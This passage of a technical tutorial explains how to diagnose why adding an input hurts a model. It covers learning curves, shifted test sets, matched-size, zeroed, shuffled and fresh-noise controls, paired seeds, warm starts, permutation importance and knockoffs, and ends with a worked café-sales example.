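A redundant input such as the window count falls between the two. Temperature and the number of open windows usually rise and fall together in the records, so the data determine their combined effect well but their separate weights poorly. With a correlation of 0.9, the errors in the two weights largely cancel on held-out days, but they stop cancelling once air conditioning makes the window count vary independently of temperature. In plain least squares with noise of variance 1, including the window count adds 1/n to the error on held-out days and about 9.5/n after this shift.

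This harm disappears with more data if training moves the unneeded weight towards zero. But a ridge penalty that stays in proportion to the average error keeps some weight on the windows, however long the records are. The table compares the inputs by the full model's error minus the restricted model's when n is large. It uses squared error for the die and windows and log loss for the car park.

| Extra input | Held-out difference | Shifted difference |
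|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/n | 1/n |
| Window count, no penalty | 1/n | 9.5/n |
| Window count, ridge penalty of 0.1 | levels off at 0.007 | levels off at 0.118 |
| Car park | levels off at −0.34 | levels off at 0.66 |

Even without a penalty, a gap in shifted error that shrinks with more data doesn't prove that chance correlations caused it. More demonstrations narrowed the gap between robot policies with long and short histories, but possibly by covering more of the situations that arise in rollouts. Varying the amount of data is most informative when the experimenter plots held-out and shifted error separately. A held-out gap that shrinks towards zero fits chance correlations, whereas a shifted gap that persists while the full model leads on held-out data fits a predictor that fails in use.

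Comparing only two dataset sizes is risky, because error doesn't always fall smoothly as data grows. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves, which plot error against the number of training examples, for many standard methods on 265 tabular datasets. About 14% of the curves either rose significantly somewhere or failed to show steadily diminishing returns. The figure was 27.9% for plain neural networks and 1.5% for decision trees. Rescaling the inputs rarely fixed the problem.

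Some error curves have a peak, which for certain linear methods comes where the number of examples equals the number of inputs. The full model's peak comes later because it has more inputs. At 57 examples, a least-squares model with 55 inputs is near its peak, while a model with five inputs is well past its own. Someone who compared the two at 20 and 57 examples could see the gap between their errors widen and wrongly conclude that chance correlations weren't responsible.

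Two models' learning curves can cross even when both are smooth. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of decision trees with logistic regression on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, and the trees, which are more complex, did better when data was plentiful. A restricted model that wins at one dataset size therefore may not win at another, as Agarwal and colleagues suspected of earlier reports on robot policies.

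Viering and Loog recommend spacing the training set sizes by a constant ratio, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. They also warn against tuning a model once and reusing those settings at every size, because the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data. A ridge penalty that suits the full model at 2,000 examples may be far too weak at 250, which would exaggerate the harm from the extra input.

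### What a wider model changes

Widening a model's layers should reduce both training and held-out error if the model has too little capacity. If the model is overfitting, its training error is already low, so widening it may not help.

The full model contains the restricted one, so limited capacity alone can't make its best fit worse. Widening the full model is therefore most useful when the experimenter narrowed it to keep the number of weights equal. If its training error then falls to the restricted model's level or below, the narrowing probably explains why its training error was higher.

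When the restricted model does worse everywhere, widening it can help show why. The missing input may have carried information found nowhere else, or it may only have supplied something a larger model could compute from the other inputs. Suppose the owner removes a column of squared temperatures and uses a small network. If the training error is 10% at the original width, 7% at four times the width and 5% at sixteen times, matching the full model, the network was probably too small to compute the squares accurately. If the missing column held tourist numbers that can't be inferred from the other inputs, widening shouldn't lower held-out error. It might still lower training error by allowing the network to memorise individual days, so the owner needs to check both training and held-out error.

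Bahri and colleagues find that, for a fixed set of examples, the loss of a very wide network approaches a limit as the network widens, and its distance from that limit is proportional to 1/width. If doubling the width lowers the loss from 0.408 to 0.404, all further widening should lower it by only about another 0.004. A gap of 0.05 between the full and restricted models at that point isn't due to their width.

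Lower held-out error in a wider model doesn't prove that the smaller model lacked capacity. In double descent, held-out error falls after training error has reached zero, so the model could already fit the training data. Widening can also make optimisation easier, which lowers training error even if the smaller model could have represented the better fit.

Model size is often not the cause. Wang and colleagues merged sound and pictures earlier in their network, which reduced the number of weights by 37% and raised accuracy by 1.4 points, so a lack of capacity did not explain why the larger network did worse. Matching the number of weights also made no difference to the robot policies.

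Adding layers is a poorer test than widening them, because depth can itself cause optimisation failure. The convolutional shortcuts that raised error in the 110-layer network had given good results in an earlier 34-layer network. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that overly deep networks often have higher training and test error than shallower ones, even with methods meant to stabilise training. The book suggests that the ratio of depth to width matters, so deepening a network as a test may introduce a new problem.

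### Choosing a shifted test set

Using the café's car park as a predictor would look harmless in a test on an unusually rainy summer. The weather would differ from the training data, but office workers would still park there, so the model that used the car park would probably have the lower error. To find out whether a model relies on a suspected predictor, the owner needs test days on which that predictor no longer works, such as those after the hotel took over the car park.

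Many public benchmarks don't meet this condition. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) examines a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, in which models with higher accuracy on the original distribution usually also have higher accuracy on shifted data. The pattern is puzzling if models often rely on spurious features, because the most accurate models should then often do badly after a shift. The paper derives conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. Most of the leading test sets it examined still showed the pattern, which suggests that their shifts don't make spurious features harmful.

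*Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of a satellite image dataset whose test images date from several years after its training images. This gap doesn't reverse the spurious relations in the training data, so a full model could pass such a test while relying heavily on one of those relations.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several other datasets on which models with better held-out performance did worse under shifted conditions. Researchers commonly choose models by held-out performance, even when they want to study performance under a shift. On these datasets, that choice discards the models that do best under the shift before the shifted test. In an ablation, it could make the full model look worse than necessary, or lead the experimenter to keep a version that relied especially heavily on the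 extra input.

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a suspected relation. These help with diagnosis, but the owner may need a different test to choose a model. If the hotel rents the car park only on weekends, the old relation still holds five days in seven. That is more than the two-thirds needed for the full model to be more accurate overall, even though the restricted model would do better in a test on weekends alone.

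A failure on the right test set doesn't show how the model came to rely on the predictor. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on tasks easy enough that the classifiers should have succeeded. They found two separate causes of reliance on spurious features, one geometric and one statistical. They had to design experiments to isolate each cause, because training, held-out and shifted error alone would not have separated them.

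### Mixed causes

Several causes can act at once. The experimenter can roughly estimate how much each contributes by comparing the difference between the full and restricted models' errors in training, on held-out data and after the shift. Suppose the restricted model again has errors of 10%, 12% and 15%, and the full model has 12%, 18% and 27%. The full model's error is higher by 2 points in training, 6 on held-out data and 12 after the shift. Of the final 12 points, 2 were already there in training, another 4 appear on new examples, and the last 6 appear when conditions change.

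These parts interact, so fixing one problem may reveal more of another. Suppose longer training brings the full model's error to 7% on training data, 17% on held-out data and 26% after the shift. Its training error is then three points lower than the restricted model's, but its error is still five points higher on held-out data and eleven points higher after the shift. The optimisation failure had been hiding overfitting, and fixing that failure improved the final result by only one point.

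One part of a network can also overfit while another is still undertrained. Wang and colleagues found that the part that processed sound overfitted faster than the part that processed pictures, so no single stopping time suited both. Early stopping tended to leave the picture part undertrained. They measured overfitting between two moments in training with an overfitting-to-generalisation ratio, which divides the growth in the gap between training and held-out loss by the fall in held-out loss. If the gap grows by 0.03 while held-out loss falls by 0.01, the ratio is 3, meaning that most of what the network learned in that period didn't carry over to held-out data.

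*Modality Competition* explains the harm from joint training differently. It divides training into an early phase, in which the network picks up patterns, and a later one, in which it refines them. Joint and single-input training differ mainly in the early phase. A network that missed a useful pattern early on might still reach low training error by memorising examples, so it could produce the same errors as one that fitted noise in the extra input. Wang and colleagues' success with reweighted training doesn't show which explanation is right, because changing the weight on each input's training signal could help in either case.

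### Opposite effects behind one average

An average over tasks can mix cases with different causes. When Bohde and colleagues removed past states from networks that execute algorithms, the average score rose, but scores fell on seven of the 30 algorithms. Overfitting may explain some of the gains and harder training some of the losses, so a designer can learn little from the average about a new algorithm. The training loss for each algorithm would be more informative.

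The effect of removing past states on a single algorithm can reverse when the training setup changes. With a separate network for each algorithm, the removal raised the score on Knuth–Morris–Pratt, a string-matching algorithm, from 4.0% to 19.0%. When one processor learned all 30 algorithms together, it lowered the score from 51.9% to 25.2%. Heapsort showed the opposite pattern, losing about one point when trained separately and gaining almost 23 when trained jointly. The average score rose in both setups.

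Averages over test cases have the same weakness. Suppose that after a shift, the restricted model is right on 80% of days in each half of the test set, while the full model is right on 90% in one half and 70% in the other. The two models tie overall, even though the extra input helps in one half and hurts in the other.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, studied widely used test sets where accuracy on the line held overall. They found subsets in which higher held-out accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy, and some of these made up more than half of the test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models in one setting and looked for examples from another that the most accurate models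 got wrong. They also separated out examples that were hard to classify, since a model can fail on those without relying on anything spurious.

An experimenter with only one full and one restricted model can't search this way, because any two models will disagree on some examples by chance. It is safer to use the suspected predictor to choose the groups before looking at the results. The café owner could compare the models separately on days when the car park and the forecast agree and on days when they conflict. If the full model does worse than the restricted model only on days when they conflict, it probably relies too much on the car park. If it does worse by about the same amount on both kinds of day, chance correlations in the other inputs or poor training are more likely causes.

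## Controls that isolate the effect of the extra input

Removing an input takes away information, but it usually also changes the number of weights, the paths that training signals follow, and the best learning rate and penalties for the model. Any of these changes can raise or lower the error by itself, so each needs its own control.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) shows that most of the apparent benefit of memory in a simulated task came from knowing how many steps had passed. An agent had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world, where it could see only the area in front of it. Agents with an LSTM, a component that carries a memory from step to step, succeeded 25 percentage points more often than agents without memory. But the memory also let an agent count its steps, which is useful when time is limited and the reward shrinks as time passes. When Reveron-Fonseca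 gave the step number to a memoryless network as large as the LSTM, it came within 3.3 points of the LSTM's success rate.

### Size, zeros and training paths

Suppose the café owner's network has one hidden layer of 64 units and a single output. Counting the constant that each unit adds, it has 449 weights when its inputs are five weather readings and 3,649 when they also include fifty dice. The owner can make the two networks nearly equal in size by widening the restricted one to 521 hidden units, which gives it 3,648 weights. The number of weights may explain the harm if the widened network does as badly as the full one, but not if it still does better. In the grid world, nearly quadrupling the memoryless network's weights brought no measurable benefit unless the network also received the step number.

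Networks with the same number of weights can still differ in capacity, because 521 hidden units can compute functions that 64 can't. A second control therefore keeps the full architecture but replaces the extra inputs with zeros during both training and testing. A weight on a zero input never affects a prediction or receives a training signal, so this network can compute exactly the same functions as the restricted one.

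If the network with zeros does worse than the restricted one, the starting weights may be the cause. Common methods draw smaller starting weights when a unit has more inputs, so that its weighted sum stays about the same size. When 50 of the 55 inputs are dice values set to zero, the variance of each sum starts at one-eleventh of its usual value. The weather readings then have less influence early in training.

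Connections to past states need a further control because they carry information forward and gradients back during training. An experimenter can pass the values forward while blocking the gradients, as Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did with breadth-first search. If this removes the harm, the harm came from the way later errors adjusted earlier steps. If removing the connection makes training harder, the experimenter can keep it at first and gradually close it with a penalised gate, as Bohde and colleagues did.

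Reveron-Fonseca's version of the zero control erased the LSTM's state before every step. The network kept all its weights, but 4,096 of them no longer received any signal, so it controlled for memory but not for capacity. With the step number added, the memoryless LSTM came within about five points of the ordinary one.

### Shuffled records and fresh noise

Replacing the extra input with zeros removes its variation as well as its information. To keep the variation, the owner can shuffle the window count across the training days, so that each day gets the count from another day. The shuffled column keeps the same distribution but has no real relation to sales or temperature. With several extra inputs, the owner should move each day's values together to preserve the correlations among them. For a robot policy, the experimenter should exchange whole histories, since shuffling single images would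 also destroy their order.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) discuss shuffling an input and retraining the model. They say this gives a better statistical comparison than dropping the input because it keeps the number of inputs the same.

Shuffling an input replaces its chance correlations with new ones. If a model trained on the shuffled input does as badly as the full model, the harm doesn't depend on what the input measures. If the shuffled-input model does as well as the restricted model, the harm comes from the input's real relation to the target or to the other inputs, as when a network relies on a simple but imperfect feature. If the shuffled-input model does worse than the full model, the real input contains useful information that offsets some of the harm.

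The shuffled column must stay fixed throughout training. Drawing new values each time the network processes an example is a separate control. In a linear model, fresh noise of variance v with a weight of u adds vu² to the average squared error. No chance correlation lasts from one pass to the next, so the model can't offset this added error by fitting one, and the best weight is zero. Fresh noise can still make each training step less accurate.

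The difference between fresh noise and zeros measures how much a varying input disturbs training. The difference between a fixed shuffle and fresh noise measures the harm from chance correlations. The difference between the real input and the shuffled one measures the effect of the real relations. These measures are approximate for a network because fresh noise also acts as a penalty that can improve predictions.

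### Tuning and repeated runs

A learning rate or penalty that suits one model may not suit the other, so the experimenter should tune both with the same number of trials. If the gap between them then disappears, the shared settings had caused it. *MambaSL* (2026), a study of time-series classifiers, searched for good settings again for each ablated version. Removing one component left only an eighth of the possible combinations of settings, so the researchers widened the search for that version. Its accuracy improved, though it still did worse on some datasets.

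Reveron-Fonseca chose learning rates using three random seeds and did not reuse those seeds in the later comparisons. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. For a network that received the last four observations, the best of three rates gave an average validation success of 0.42 over training, and the next best gave 0.31.

The final comparison needs several seeds, with both models trained on each. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, explains why pairing helps. If X and Y are the two models' scores, then

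Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Two models' scores from the same seed and data tend to rise and fall together. This positive covariance reduces the variance of the difference between the scores. The experimenter should therefore report an interval for the average paired difference, which is more informative than separate error bars for each model.

Three seeds are too few for a firm conclusion. Du uses a test that repeatedly flips the signs of the paired differences at random and counts how often their average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Three differences have only eight sign patterns, so apart from small sampling errors the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/8, or 0.25. On one news-classification task, an improvement of 1.03 points had a p-value of 0.003 in an ordinary unpaired test but about 0.24 in this one. Du expects five seeds to be enough for moderate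 effects, but the lowest possible p-value is then 2/32, or 0.0625, so a 5% threshold requires at least six seeds.

A 95% interval based on the t-distribution is also very wide with three seeds. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) uses the required multiplier of 4.303, so the interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average difference. With ten seeds, it would extend about 0.7 standard deviations.

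To detect a true difference of δ four times out of five, an experimenter needs roughly

7.85V / δ²

pairs, where V is the variance of the paired difference. In the grid world, about ten pairs were enough to detect a ten-point difference in final success. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would have needed about a hundred, because 76% of its variation came from randomness in the test episodes.

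A wide interval can also be a sign of unstable training. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) trained networks with different attention patterns from scratch. On one type of problem, its proposed pattern beat ordinary attention by 17.0 points, with an interval from 12.9 to 21.6. On logic problems, the proposed pattern beat another pattern by 17.9 points, but the interval ran from 8.3 to 35.0 because training was unstable on one seed.

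New seeds don't provide new data. If every run uses the same thirty days of records, the dice have the same chance correlations with sales every time, and the interval can be narrow even if the result holds only for those days. The owner should use different training days for each pair of runs and reshuffle the control column each time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) also warns against running ablations under only one set of conditions, because a component that helps on average may hurt in extreme cases.

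### Starting from the restricted solution

A *warm start* tests whether the full model keeps a good solution when it starts from one. The experimenter trains the restricted model, copies its weights into the full model, and sets the first-layer weights on the extra input to zero, so the two models make identical predictions. The experimenter then continues training all the weights in the full model.

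If the warm-started model's training error falls while its held-out error rises, training on the extra input moves the model from a good solution to an overfitted one. If its held-out error stays low and its training error ends below that of a full model trained normally, normal training had an optimisation failure. If both models reach the same training error but the warm-started one predicts new cases better, many functions fit the examples, and the starting point determines which one training finds.

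d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, found this last pattern in image networks. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, and saved copies along the way. They then rewrote each copy as the equivalent fully connected network, removed the constraints that had held many weights at zero and others equal, and trained it for another 100 epochs.

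The convolutional network reached about 72% test accuracy, while a fully connected network with ordinary starting weights reached at most 57.5%. Starting the fully connected network from the weights of an untrained convolutional network raised that maximum to 62.5%. When d'Ascoli and colleagues removed the convolutional constraints after about 20 epochs of training, the resulting fully connected network did slightly better than the fully trained convolutional one.

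The extra connections didn't cause overfitting after the warm start, as test accuracy kept rising while training loss fell to zero. Weights that the convolutional network would have held at zero made up at most 8% of the total weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), compared with about 97% in the ordinary network. The larger network could therefore represent a good solution and stay near it, but ordinary training ended elsewhere. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) describes such solutions as hard to reach with stochastic gradient descent.

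If a warm start adds the extra input late in training, the input may look harmless only because the model has already fitted the training data and has almost stopped changing. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that networks released late kept almost the same accuracy as the convolutional network they came from. Trying several release times guards against this.

The restricted model should also get the same additional training, because lowering the learning rate late in training can improve accuracy by itself. The fully connected networks trained at a rate of 0.01, a tenth of the convolutional network's. D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which rate would be fair, but they found a similar pattern with the Adam optimizer.

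A warm start is less useful for ordinary least squares. When examples outnumber inputs, there is normally only one best fit, so the weights on the dice end up the same from any starting point if training runs long enough.

### What scrambling a trained model measures

Scrambling an input at test time takes much less compute than retraining without it, but it measures how much the model relies on the input, not whether including the input made the model worse. In the earlier ridge regression on temperature and the window count, the squared error was 0.015 above the unavoidable noise. Shuffling the window count raised this excess error to 0.126, while retraining without the window count lowered it to 0.008.

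The rise in error after shuffling one input is its *permutation importance*, which can depend greatly on whether the experimenter uses training or held-out data. Hooker and Mentch show that, for least squares, shuffling an input with variance 1 and learned weight a raises the average squared error on the training data by 2a². A die roll with a weight of 0.15 therefore has an importance of about 0.045 on the training data, which makes it look useful even though it is unrelated to the target.

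If an input is independent of the others, with true weight w and fitted weight a, it contributes (w − a)² to the expected error on new data. Shuffling the input changes this contribution to w² + a², and the rise of 2aw is its expected importance. A die roll unrelated to the target has a true weight of zero, so its expected importance is also zero. High importance on training data but none on held-out data therefore suggests a chance correlation.

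The die adds error on held-out data even though its measured importance there is zero, because shuffled throws cause as much error as the real ones. Replacing every throw with the average would lower the error by about 0.02, which is all the error the die adds.

Shuffling also creates cases that never occur. If the owner shuffles only the window count, some freezing days will have every window open. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of people who finished high school before they were born. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a similar problem in astronomy, where one input is a density calculated from three others. If any one of the four is shuffled, the density no longer matches the other three.

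Hooker and Mentch showed that shuffling can overstate the importance of correlated inputs, using ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. For random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, shuffling ranked these two above three other inputs with the same true weight. For linear models, it ranked them correctly. The error arose because shuffling moved cases into regions with almost no training examples, where the flexible models had no reliable basis for their predictions.

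Several alternatives gave similar rankings, including dropping an input and retraining, shuffling it and retraining, and drawing new values for it that fit the other inputs. On a real dataset of bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after shuffling and retraining, presumably because other inputs contained much of the same information.

Borgonovo and colleagues' method avoids most impossible cases without retraining the model. It transforms the inputs to a Gaussian scale, predicts each one from the others, and shuffles only the part left unexplained. The new cases follow the original distribution if the dependence between the inputs has a particular form, called a Gaussian copula. In the ridge example, this shuffling leaves the expected error at 0.015, because the window count adds no information once the temperature is known. The result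 shows that the input is redundant, but it takes ordinary shuffling to show that the model relies on it anyway.

An experimenter can also check whether ordinary shuffling gives reliable scores. In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) add a column of random numbers to a random forest's inputs before training. They then test whether shuffling a real input moves cases further from the training examples behind each prediction than shuffling the random column does. The test detected unreliable scores in small simulations but lost power as the number of inputs grew, because distances between cases became too similar.

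### Ablating parts of a trained network

The same difficulties arise when experimenters remove an internal component, and a coding mistake can add to them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, studied attention heads, which run in parallel in each attention layer of a transformer. One ordinary-looking method of switching off a head in GPT-2 actually zeroed part of the layer's output after the heads had been mixed together. The effects it measured correlated at only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

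Accuracy can also hide an effect. GPT-2 scored 0% on Huang's arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its score. It scored 99.5% on a copying task, where an ablation could lower the probability it assigned to the correct answers without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the correct answer, which could still vary on both tasks.

Huang selected five heads using half the copying examples and tested them on the other half to check that they mattered more than other heads. Removing one of them lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. None of 1,000 random sets of five had as large an effect. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and became weaker in a larger run.

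Zero is also an arbitrary replacement for an internal signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists alternatives, including the signal's average and its value on a different input. Averages can also be unlike the values the network normally produces, so *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its main ablations with zeros, averages and values from altered inputs.

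A component can be important even if removing it causes only a small drop in performance. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) discusses the *Hydra effect*, in which later layers of a language model partly compensate for a missing attention layer. The drop then understates what the layer contributed when it was present.

### Removing inputs and retraining

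Much of a drop in test accuracy can come from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an image classifier trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, while classifiers trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed, but the first classifier had never learned to use it in that form.

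Hooker and colleagues' method, *remove-and-retrain*, checks rankings of pixels by importance. It removes the pixels ranked most important from every training and test image and trains new networks on the altered images. A large fall in accuracy means the removed pixels contained useful information that the remaining pixels couldn't replace. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels were either useless or redundant. They distinguish these cases by removing increasing shares of the pixels, since accuracy may fall only when the last copy of some information is gone.

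Retraining has its own problems when the removed pixels differ from image to image. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the method favours blurry importance maps. Removing the same input from every example, as in most of the ablations discussed so far, avoids the first problem because the gap is always in the same place.

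### Knockoff variables

When there are many candidate inputs, retraining without each one takes a lot of compute, and some will appear useful by chance. Candès, Fan and colleagues developed a method that limits such false positives in *Panning for Gold* (2016). They call an input *null* if the target is independent of it once all the other inputs are known, which includes both irrelevant and redundant inputs.

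Each input gets an artificial partner called a *knockoff*, made without looking at the target. Exchanging any inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all inputs and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff of the window count therefore has the same correlation with temperature as the real count. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the inputs and all the knockoffs.
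2. Give each input a score, such as the absolute size of its weight minus that of its knockoff's weight.
3. Choose the smallest positive threshold t for which (1 + the number of scores at or below −t) / (the number of scores at or above t) is no more than q.
4. Keep the inputs with scores of at least t.

A null input's score is equally likely to be positive or negative, because swapping the input with its knockoff changes only the score's sign. The number of large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many null inputs have large positive scores.

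Candès and colleagues prove that this procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of null inputs among those kept, to at most q. The guarantee holds for any number of examples and any relation between the inputs and the target, but it requires independent examples from a single distribution, and the experimenter must know how the inputs are distributed. The method still worked well in simulations that used estimated input distributions. Successive moments in a robot's run aren't independent, so the guarantee doesn't cover them directly.

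The method limits false discoveries but can still miss useful inputs. When two Gaussian inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the simplest construction gives each a correlation of 0.8 with its own knockoff, which makes an input hard to distinguish from its knockoff. The formula also means that when q is 0.1, the method keeps either no inputs or at least ten. An owner with five useful weather readings would have to raise q to 0.2 to keep only those five.

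Candès and colleagues propose the *conditional randomisation test* for a single suspected input. The owner repeatedly draws artificial window counts that are plausible for each day's temperature, and checks how often they appear at least as important as the real counts. This can take a lot of computation because it may require fitting a model for each draw.

Both methods test whether an input adds information, not whether it harms a trained model. The car park input would pass because it did predict busy days in the records, and neither method can show that this relation will end.

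### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the owner has records of 2,500 days and wants to know whether fifty sensor readings from the office block help a network predict busy days. The owner sets aside 500 days for a final test and uses the other 2,000 for ten pairs of runs. Each pair has a different random split, with 1,600 days for training and 400 for measuring error, and every control in the pair uses that same split.

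Before looking at any results, the owner decides that differences of less than one percentage point don't matter. A difference is negligible if its whole 95% interval lies between −1 and 1, and important if the whole interval lies outside that range. If the interval crosses either limit, the owner adds ten more pairs once, then stops even if the difference is still unsettled. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because the training sets overlap, so the owner treats borderline results with caution.

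With shared settings, the restricted model has a held-out error of 12.0% and the full model 17.0%. Tuning them separately lowers these to 11.8% and 15.5%, so the settings caused 1.3 points of the original five-point gap. The owner then tunes and runs each control:

| Model | Held-out error | Compared with | Difference in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 11.8% | – | – |
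| Restricted, widened to match weights | 11.9% | Restricted | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) |
| Full architecture, zeros | 12.0% | Restricted | 0.2 (−0.3 to 0.7) |
| Full architecture, fresh noise | 12.2% | Zeros | 0.2 (−0.3 to 0.7) |
| Full architecture, fixed shuffle | 14.9% | Fresh noise | 2.7 (2.2 to 3.2) |
| Full model, real readings | 15.5% | Fixed shuffle | 0.6 (0.1 to 1.1) |

The number of weights, the architecture and the disturbance from varying inputs make no important difference. Chance correlations account for 2.7 of the remaining 3.7 points. The last interval crosses the one-point limit, so the owner runs ten more pairs. The difference stays at 0.6, but the interval narrows to between 0.3 and 0.9, so the difference is negligible under the rule.

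A warm start supports this diagnosis. When the owner continues training from the restricted solution with the sensors connected, training error falls from 9% to 5%, while held-out error rises from 11.8% to 15.2%. The restricted model gets the same additional training, and its held-out error stays at 11.8%. The full model therefore started from a good solution and moved away from it by fitting the training days more closely.

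Shuffling the sensor readings in the trained full model raises its held-out error from 15.5% to 24%. Without the retrained controls, the owner might have taken this increase as a reason to keep the sensors.

All the differences are now settled, so the owner uses the 500 reserved days to compare the tuned models once. The full model's error is 3.5 points higher, with an interval from 3.0 to 4.0, so the owner removes the sensors. If many more days of records become available, the owner should repeat the comparison, since any useful information in the sensors might then outweigh the harm.
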